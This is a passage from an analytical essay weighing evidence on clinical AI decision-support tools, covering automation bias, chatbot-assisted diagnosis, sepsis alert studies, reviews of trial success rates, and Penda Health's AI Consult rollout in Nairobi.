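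The harm from bad advice was therefore about four times as large as the benefit from good advice. If a tool's advice were as bad as the biased model's for one patient in five and as good as the ordinary model's for the rest, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. Half of the predictions in the experiment came from biased models, presumably a far larger share than in any tool a hospital would knowingly keep. Critics also doubt that experiments like this can measure how clinicians rely on a tool they use every day.

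Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians spot a model's errors, so Jabbour and colleagues gave some participants images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such images help only if clinicians know which features the model should use and remember to check.

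Later studies have also found that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated test of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when given wrong advice than when unaided. It also reports that people defer more to a model when its output is hard to check, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong answer.

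Training may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers. The group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may be because the good advice raised scores.

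*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Of these, 79% agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. Three-quarters would trust it for stable patients, but only 44% would for critically ill ones. This caution may be sensible, since models can be less accurate for sicker patients, as Epic's sepsis model was in Massachusetts. But the severity of a patient's illness is only a rough guide to whether a particular prediction is right.

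### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored all of the doctor's reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the tests to order next. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

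The doctors with access used the chatbot, so they must have either failed to ask for its best answers or not accepted them. Goh and colleagues suspect the questions were part of the problem. The researchers had refined the prompts they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the doctors had no training and wrote their own. The model's 92% score also comes from only three attempts at six cases, and its lead over the doctors without GPT-4 could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

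Some other trials have had better results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant in conditions closer to a normal working day. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favoured the assistant because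 doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

This study also gives a rare measure of how often doctors and the assistant make the same error. The assistant ran in the background even when doctors could not see it. In those cases, when its main suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first 38.8% of the time. Showing them the suggestion for those patients could only have confirmed their mistake. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, they put it first 55.8% of the time. The increase would be a large effect of automation bias if real, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

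Other researchers have tried to improve how doctors and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through a case jointly with the doctor. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 doctors in Pakistan after a course that covered language models. Cusacovich and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests gains may depend on training or a collaborative routine, and not on access alone.

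Some studies contradict Goh's finding that a chatbot made no difference, but the finding that wrong advice misleads people has mostly held up. The effect on time is less consistent. Consultations with the Spanish assistant took 10.7% longer, but Goh and colleagues found no clear difference. Even two extra minutes per case is modest compared with the delays nurses in Thailand described. Poor joint decisions therefore better explain why accurate tools don't improve care than why they disrupt it.

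### Better than the doctor, or better than the model?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People and AI did better together when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

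The example of the doctor and the 90% model shows how this can happen without anyone behaving foolishly. With the model's help she scored 85%, which was worse than the model alone but better than she did alone. Whether the combination failed depends on the alternative. If a doctor is going to make the decision anyway, the hospital should compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't. The model's solo score matters only if the hospital could let the model decide.

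With some tools, doctors do better with real patients than they do unaided. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews two randomised trials of software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In one trial, of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. In the other, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Doctors in mammography trials have also found more cancers with AI, although the routine for reading the mammograms changed too.

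These tools may succeed because their advice is easy to check. If the software marks a fold in the bowel wall, the doctor can look again and decide in seconds. She can't check a 40% chance of disease this way on an X-ray she has already studied. Neither colonoscopy trial measured cancers or deaths, though, and much of the gain in the smaller trial came from small adenomas.

### Going back to working without the tool

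Clinicians who work with a model for long enough may get worse at working without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI. According to Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards.

If the doctors really had lost skill, this would also do harm while the software was switched on. A doctor can correct a model only if she can see what it has missed. As she loses that ability, she will make more of the same errors as the model.

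But this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else at the clinics may have changed. The doctors may also have been less attentive without the software, in which case they might recover quickly. Sánchez concludes that studies of this type don't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The drop also doesn't mean that patients were worse off overall, since in the randomised trials doctors found adenomas in 9 to 14 more patients per 100 when the software was on.

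### Letting the model decide alone

If clinicians and models combine badly, one solution is to stop combining them. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on the radiologist study, and physician-scientist Eric Topol proposed this for radiology. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

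They call their proposal role separation. Rajpurkar considers the case allocation model its most promising version. In this model, a hospital sorts scans by how complex and clear they are. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* explains that AI would handle some scans, radiologists would handle others, and the two would share the rest. The aim is to give each the work suited to its "unique capabilities" and to avoid automation bias and automation neglect.

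Agarwal and colleagues calculated how such a division might work for one finding, a hazy area in the lung. The model reads every X-ray first. If it is confident enough, its answer stands. Otherwise the X-ray goes to a radiologist, who in most cases does not see the model's prediction, because uncertain predictions were the ones that had made the radiologists less accurate. Even if missing the finding were extremely serious, radiologists would need to read only 51% of the X-rays. This arrangement would produce fewer serious errors than radiologists working alone, and it would save $4.90 per X-ray, compared with the roughly $10 that each human reading costs.

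*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, goes much further. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the results worse. They say doctors tend to distrust algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and may lose skill as they rely on them. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of care by 2030. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in it and in OpenAI.

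Models working alone have already done well at narrow tasks with real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial that the essay cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Sánchez describes a system that screened 900 people for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% met the targets set for the US regulator.

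### Liability, unusual patients and written cases

The American Medical Association opposes taking doctors out of these decisions. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". One reason is that someone has to answer for mistakes. epocrates points out that US regulation and liability rules assume a human supervisor, and that insurers have no category for care without a clinician. A hospital that let a model clear X-rays by itself could not be sure who was responsible for a missed cancer.

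This is a serious obstacle for hospitals, but it isn't evidence that a supervised model makes better decisions. If a doctor tends to accept wrong advice, requiring her signature establishes who is to blame but does little to protect the patient. Governments could also change the rules. Axios reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel have proposed licensing autonomous systems much as states license doctors. Wachter is not enthusiastic about removing doctors, however, and has argued in a book that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

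Unusual patients raise a stronger objection to case allocation. Medical Economics reports that in a few recent studies doctors still matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. Allocation is supposed to send difficult scans to people, but the hospital needs a way to recognise them. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues relies on the model's own confidence for this. A model can be confident and wrong about a kind of patient who was rare in its training data, and then no radiologist would look at the X-ray. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar acknowledges that independent bodies may need to certify such systems, and that no system can yet manage the range of work a senior trainee doctor does.

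Most of the evidence also comes from written, simulated or past cases. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts that GPT-4 received. On a ward, someone has to question and examine the patient first, and a model that scores 92% on a clinician's summary may do worse with a confused patient's own account.

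This objection also weakens the fourth view. The radiologists, the hospital clinicians and the doctors with GPT-4 made poor joint decisions in studies where they could not talk to the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test, any of which might have helped them decide whether to believe the model. The colonoscopy trials involved real patients, and the doctors in them did better with the software than without it. Those trials could not test whether the software alone would have done even better, because a doctor had to hold the camera.

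## Fifth view: the failures are exaggerated

People who hold the fifth view think decision tools fail much less than the other four views assume. Researchers and reporters write at length about a tool that goes wrong, as they did about the Epic Sepsis Model, but write little about one that gets antibiotics to patients slightly sooner. On this view, trials give a fairer picture, and the tools helped in most of them.

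The opposite claim, that almost all such tools have failed, also has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Yang and colleagues cite three reviews for it.

### The reviews behind "almost all"

The oldest is Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues' *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005), which covers 70 randomised trials found in a search of the literature up to 2003. Decision support significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of them.

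The reviewers also found four features associated with success: the advice came from a computer, appeared automatically as part of clinicians' work, reached them at the time and place of the decision, and recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. Given the overall figure of 68%, a little under half of the other systems must have done so.

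It is odd to cite this review as evidence that almost all tools fail. The review gives much stronger support to Yang and colleagues' other claim, that a tool has to be present where people decide, because automatic delivery within the workflow had the strongest association with success. Their own slide had only three of the four features, because it showed a chance of survival without recommending what to do.

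Nobody assigned these features at random, so the teams that built all four into a system may have been better at the job. The tools were also simple. According to Emerald's 2006 summary of the review, they included reminders and feedback, most printed out advice about a patient, and some used paper charts and no computer. We can learn little from them about machine learning, but they are the right evidence for testing a claim about the previous 30 years.

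The second source, by Monique Jaspers and colleagues (2011), combined the findings of 17 systematic reviews. Decision tools improved clinicians' performance in 57% of the studies that measured it, and patients' outcomes in 30% of the studies that measured them. The 30% figure is disappointing, but it is far from almost total failure.

Elwyn, Scholl and colleagues (2013), in *Many miles to go …*, did find something close to general failure, but with decision aids for patients, such as booklets, DVDs and websites. They reviewed 17 studies of attempts to bring these aids into routine care. Clinicians were supposed to give them to people facing a choice, for example about cancer screening. Many did not, because they were short of time, distrusted the content or did not think it was their job. One project paid a modest sum for handing out the aids, and distribution stopped completely once the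 payments reached their limit. The review found that none of the 17 studies showed an organisation keeping the aids in sustained use. Some of these obstacles also affect tools for clinicians, but failing to hand out a patient aid is different from rejecting a forecast.

Other reviews of older tools report figures similar to Jaspers's. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, which covers 55 trials up to 2010, counted a trial as positive if at least half of the relevant outcomes improved significantly.

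| Review | Trials or studies in which care improved | Trials or studies in which patients' outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2005) | 62 of 97 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) | 68% of 70 | not counted separately |
| Jaspers and colleagues (2011) | 52 of 91 (57%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Chronic disease review (2011) | 25 of 48 (52%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

None of these reviews measured how many tools fail after installation. To measure that, someone would have to list the tools that hospitals had installed and check several years later whether staff still used them. A trial has usually ended by then, and a review of trials would not include a tool like MYCIN, which never reached a ward. Yang and colleagues could still be right that most tools built in laboratories fail, but they cite no evidence that supports this, and more than half of the tools that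 reached a trial improved care.

### Trials of machine-learning tools

The newer trials look better still. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials of machine-learning systems that affected patients' care. Deng and colleagues cited this review to show how scarce such trials are. In 65 of the 86, the system significantly improved the main outcome. In another five, it was no worse than the alternative, which was all the researchers wanted to show. That makes 70 favourable results, or 81%. Fifteen trials showed no clear effect, and in one the system did worse than doctors.

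The main outcome in 46 of the trials was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the number of growths a doctor found. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, most of which tested software that analyzes video from a camera inside the body. Four groups ran 24 of these, including three companies, Medtronic, Fujifilm and Wision AI. The success rate was 78% in gastroenterology and 84% in the other trials, so the gastroenterology products did not raise the average.

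Han and colleagues also counted how often the systems saved or added time in the 52 trials that measured it. This bears more directly on the complaint that the tools disrupt clinical work.

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 2 | 18 | 12 | 32 |
| All other specialties | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 13 | 52 |

The results are mixed overall, but nearly all the trials in which work took longer were in gastroenterology. Those procedures may have taken longer partly because a doctor who finds more growths has more to remove, which is not a fault in the software. In other specialties, the system saved time in 16 of 20 trials and added time in only one. This is the best evidence that disruption is less common than the famous cases suggest. It is not conclusive, because timing a radiologist reading a scan leaves out phone calls and patients'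 extra journeys, and 34 of the 86 trials did not report time data.

Earlier reviews were a little less favourable. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) discusses a review of 65 trials, nearly 40% of which found no clinical benefit, and calls the results surprising. But the review itself, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, reports that 37 of the 65 trials tested traditional statistical tools rather than machine learning. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes another review, of 39 trials, in which about 77% had positive results but only about 21% had a low risk of bias.

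*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, found that tools built into the workflow did better than those that only sent passive alerts. In one American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with a decision tool. In another, of 20,506 patients, a model's forecasts triggered prompts for clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with such a conversation on record rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Two decades earlier, Kawamoto and colleagues had found much the same about how advice should be delivered, with far simpler tools.

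### TREWS and the clinicians who answered quickly

People who defend decision tools often cite sepsis systems that seem to have saved lives. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that compared care with and without an AI tool in live use in general adult medicine. They found nine, including the trial by Goh and colleagues that tested doctors using GPT-4 on written cases. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

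One study examined TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and displayed alerts in their health records for clinicians to confirm. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or nearly a fifth lower in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

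Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the two groups of patients may have differed in their risk of death. Suppose that the alert has no effect, and that 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 25% of patients with puzzling symptoms. Clinicians will tend to confirm the obvious cases first. If 800 of every 1,000 patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly are obvious cases, 130 of the 1,000 will die. If only 400 of every 1,000 of the other patients are obvious cases, 190 will die. Mortality is then six percentage points lower in the prompt group even though the alert did nothing.

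Staffing could have the same effect. A clinician on a quiet ward can answer an alert quickly and also has more time for the patient's other needs. Statistical adjustment corrects for recorded differences, but records seldom show how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the ward was. Clinicians may instead hurry to the sickest patients, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points. Taj and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as serious, mainly because of such unrecorded differences.

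Even if the groups had been identical, the study would not have measured the value of installing TREWS, which is what a hospital needs to know. Every patient in it had the alert. The study compared fast responses with slow or absent ones, so it measured only the value of acting promptly on the alert.

### Before and after

The study of COMPOSER, the University of California San Diego sepsis system whose alerts nurses screened for doctors, did compare care with and without the tool. Taj and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after its introduction. They report that deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%, and that the share of patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments rose by 5 points. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.3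 to 3.5 points.

About four in five of COMPOSER's alerts were wrong, much as with the second version of Epic's model. But the average nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month, so false alarms can't have taken up much of anyone's time. The system also gives no score when a patient's data are too unlike the data it was trained on.

The COMPOSER study compared results before and after the tool was introduced, so it has a different weakness from the TREWS study. Anything else that changed at the hospital around the same time, such as new staff or a training course on sepsis, could have caused the improvement. The researchers used the earlier period to estimate how many patients would have died without COMPOSER, allowing for the season, the number of patients, how ill they were and the existing trend in deaths. But they had no other hospital to compare with, so they could not rule out an unrelated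 change.

As with Epic's second version, the alerts may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient, because an alert can prompt clinicians to give a mildly ill patient the culture and antibiotics that the study's definition, Sepsis-3, requires. If 110 of 1,000 sepsis patients used to die, and the alerts add 100 milder cases, of whom 2 die, mortality falls from 11% to 10.2% even though the alerts saved no one. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

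A study of 19 American hospitals had a better comparison, because the hospitals belonged to one health system and switched on a tool called Advance Alert Monitor at different times. The researchers could therefore compare hospitals using the tool with hospitals still waiting for it. Among 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient's risk crossed the tool's threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the tool was running. The hospitals that adopted the tool first may already have been better organised, but an outside event that affected the whole health system at once could not explain the difference.

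Taylor and colleagues studied a tool for triage, in which an emergency nurse decides how urgently each new arrival needs care. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. According to the software company iatroX, which gives figures for 174,648 visits at three sites, the share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

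This is the opposite of what happened in the Thai clinics, where queues grew. But the objection to the COMPOSER study applies here too, because a new rota or an extra treatment room could also have saved four minutes. Nurses can also catch more critical patients by rating more people as urgent, so the rise to 83.1% is an improvement only if they did not overrate many others. Taylor's study was also not independent. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of a triage product called TriageGO, lists three of Taylor's co-authors as affiliated with the company Danaher Diagnostics.

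### Unpublished trials and expert hospitals

Researchers and companies are more likely to publish a trial that went well, so the published success rate is probably too high. Han and colleagues cite a search that readily found publications for only nine of 627 registered trials of AI technology. Many of the others were still running, but some had probably finished with disappointing results that nobody wrote up.

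Han and colleagues counted 70 favourable trials out of 86, or 81%. If another 54 trials failed and went unpublished, which is quite possible, the success rate would drop to 50%. For it to drop to 10%, low enough to say that almost all tools fail, there would have to be 614 unpublished failures and no unpublished successes. Publication bias is therefore a good reason to doubt the 81% figure, but it can hardly justify the claim that almost all tools fail, at least among those that reach a trial.

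Few tools are tested with live patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight sepsis models, including COMPOSER and a forerunner of TREWS. Most had AUROCs above 0.8, but the evidence for them was mainly retrospective. The models that hospitals do test with live patients are probably the more promising ones.

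The hospitals that run the trials are also unusual. Han and colleagues found that 54 of the 86 trials took place at a single centre, often with few patients. The hospitals with Advance Alert Monitor had specially trained nurses who reviewed the scores remotely and called the local team with any concerns. At the COMPOSER hospitals, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded to the alert by saying she would tell the doctor immediately. A hospital that buys either model without assigning someone to do this work should not expect the same results.

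This reply limits the fifth view without refuting it. The successes are real, but several come from hospitals that had already dealt with the problems the first two views describe. These hospitals had decided who would see the alert and given that person time to act on it.

### Faster treatment and the same number of deaths

The hardest objection to answer concerns what the trials measured. Taj and colleagues found that AI tools improved the process of care quite reliably, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner, but the evidence that patients lived longer or recovered better was much weaker. The older reviews also found stronger evidence for improvements in process than in patient outcomes.

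Some improvements in process are too small to matter to patients. In a Thai emergency department, a machine-learning alert for sepsis raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour to 68.4%, from 60.1% with a simpler rule-based alert. But the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, which is unlikely to save many lives. Finding more disease does not always help either. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but not significantly more of the advanced growths that are most likely to become dangerous.

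A tool may fail to improve even the process. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial of a model that searched health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. The model alone did not lead to more diagnoses (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% with usual care). When it was combined with a patient questionnaire, the figure was 15.4%.

On the other hand, many trials could not have detected a benefit to patients. A reduction in deaths is hard to detect because most patients survive anyway. The median trial in Han and colleagues' review had 359 patients. If a tool cut mortality from 4.3% to 3.6% in a trial of that size, we would expect about eight deaths without the tool and six with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

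In a large trial in Taiwan, software read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 patients and predicted who was at high risk of dying. The trial randomly determined whether each patient's doctor received the software's report and a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias but treat it cautiously, partly because the benefit was mostly among patients the software had classed as high-risk. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because the warnings were about those patients, so they are the ones who should have benefited if the tool worked.

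## Would a more capable model solve the problem?

Epic's sepsis models and Google's retinal system each do one narrow job, and Epic's first version did it badly. Large language models can comment on almost any patient, and the strongest now outscore doctors on difficult diagnoses. If tools disrupt care mainly because they are inaccurate, a much better model should raise fewer false alarms, earn clinicians' trust and improve care. If the main problem is that tools fit poorly into clinical work, clinicians will often ignore even a model that is nearly always right, and changing how they receive its advice should help more than changing the model.

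### High scores on simulated patients

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, asks questions and orders tests in a simulated case until it settles on a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of New England Journal of Medicine cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, published in The Stack, put the number of cases at 304 and asked whether a system that finds rare diseases would also recognise common ones.

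In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared a language model with hundreds of clinicians. Some of the tasks were emergency-room triage decisions based on real patients' data. The model did better than the clinicians across a wide range of tasks, according to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, and the researchers called for trials in real care.

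These results suggest that the best models are good enough at diagnosis to help at least some people. But the studies leave out most of a doctor's working day. A simulated patient answers immediately, and nobody else is waiting. Someone has already decided to consult the model and given it access to the facts. Both studies also mainly compared a model with doctors rather than measuring what doctors do with its advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did alone.

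### Four weeks in an emergency department

SHAKED, a decision tool for emergency doctors, combines several language models. Researchers evaluated it in a four-week study of 1,138 patients in a busy hospital department with two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in Nature Medicine. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

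Doctors also used the tool less as their shifts went on. Each extra hour reduced the odds of opening it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of her shift (odds of 1.5 to 1) would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue and the extra effort of using the software. That is plausible, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have fewer new patients and more unfinished tasks, and so less need for diagnostic advice. Fatigue also can't easily explain the fall from one week to the next, since shifts presumably stayed the same length. Some doctors may have tried the tool out of curiosity and then decided it wasn't worth the time.

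The doctors could have been right about that. An output can be clinically appropriate without adding anything the doctor didn't know, and a rating of 99 out of 100 doesn't show whether the advice changed her decision or repeated what she had already planned. The doctors still used the tool for some decisions, and the odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If the tool helps mainly with a few kinds of decision, 30% might be a sensible level of use.

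SHAKED is a strong example for people who emphasise fit, because its advice was good and most doctors' use of it fell away within a month. It is weaker evidence that the tool could not help. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit that had it, though that could be due to chance, and low use would have diluted any effect on length of stay. We also can't tell from one department over four weeks whether use would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

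### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried several designs in the same workplace. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that Penda started in 2019 with simple rules that displayed reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, staff adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to more than 90%. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the reminders don't account for the whole increase, but a tool that couldn't reason about a patient seems to have helped a lot. However, it covered only the conditions for which someone had written rules.

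In February 2024, Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which used a large language model. A clinician who wanted feedback clicked a button in the health record, chose a topic such as documentation or patient management, and read the reply. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of patient episodes over eight months (56,050 of 258,106). Use rose from 4% to 47%, the opposite of what happened with SHAKED. Korom and colleagues put uptake of this version at about 60% of visits, a figure that may describe the months just before Penda replaced it.

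The researchers also asked 42 staff for their views. Clinicians found the tool easy to use and largely believed its answers, but whether they used it depended partly on how complex the case seemed. Obong'o and colleagues warned that overconfidence will make a tool less useful if clinicians have to ask for its help. A clinician who has mistaken a serious illness for a simple one has no reason to consult it. Zimmerman had made the same criticism of earlier decision tools.

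More accurate advice would not have helped in the visits where nobody asked for it. When someone did ask, the advice was already quite good. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%, though some of those notes presumably needed no changes.

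The review also supports the case for a better model, because the tool gave harmful advice in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. Clinicians carried 67 of those recommendations, more than half, into their final notes, although they changed nothing in most encounters. The fourth view predicts this kind of poor joint decision. In 118 encounters, the clinician's own notes had contained a risk that was gone after she used the tool. An earlier audit by Penda's own team had found no unsafe replies among 100 cases, so the measured rate of harmful advice depends heavily on who is judging.

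### What Penda changed in 2025

The second version of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, automatically sends the clinician's notes to a language model whenever she finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red alert pops up for her to acknowledge before she can continue, though she can keep her original decision.

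This is close to what Yang and colleagues meant by unremarkable AI, but the design took a lot of adjustment. Penda had considered checking the notes only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Another fault set off a new red alert each time someone acknowledged an old one.

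Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. Models that reason at length before replying would have given better advice on hard questions, but Penda put speed first because advice had to arrive while the clinician could still act on it.

From late January to mid-April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the tool. The model also ran for the others, without showing them its output. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. The researchers treated the first month as a settling-in period. Staff got training at the start, but the tool was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and clinicians often disregarded its red alerts. Penda rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average, and adjusted the model's instructions.

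In March, Penda began coaching people to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and managers showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than their colleagues without it.

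| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Three of the four reductions grew even though the default model, GPT-4o, stayed the same. The estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain some of the growth. The alerts are clearer evidence. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. After the changes, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

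This is the best evidence that delivery and support can matter when the model stays the same. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because Penda made the tool faster, adjusted the instructions and started the coaching within a few weeks of each other. The comparison between the button and the automatic version is even harder to interpret, because uptake, alerts and support all differed.

A model can give the right advice without the clinician seeing it, as may have happened before one infant's death. The infant came in during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen these. They judged that following the advice might have prevented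 the death.

### Fewer errors, but longer visits

The reductions from March onwards imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These are useful improvements, but many visits still had errors.

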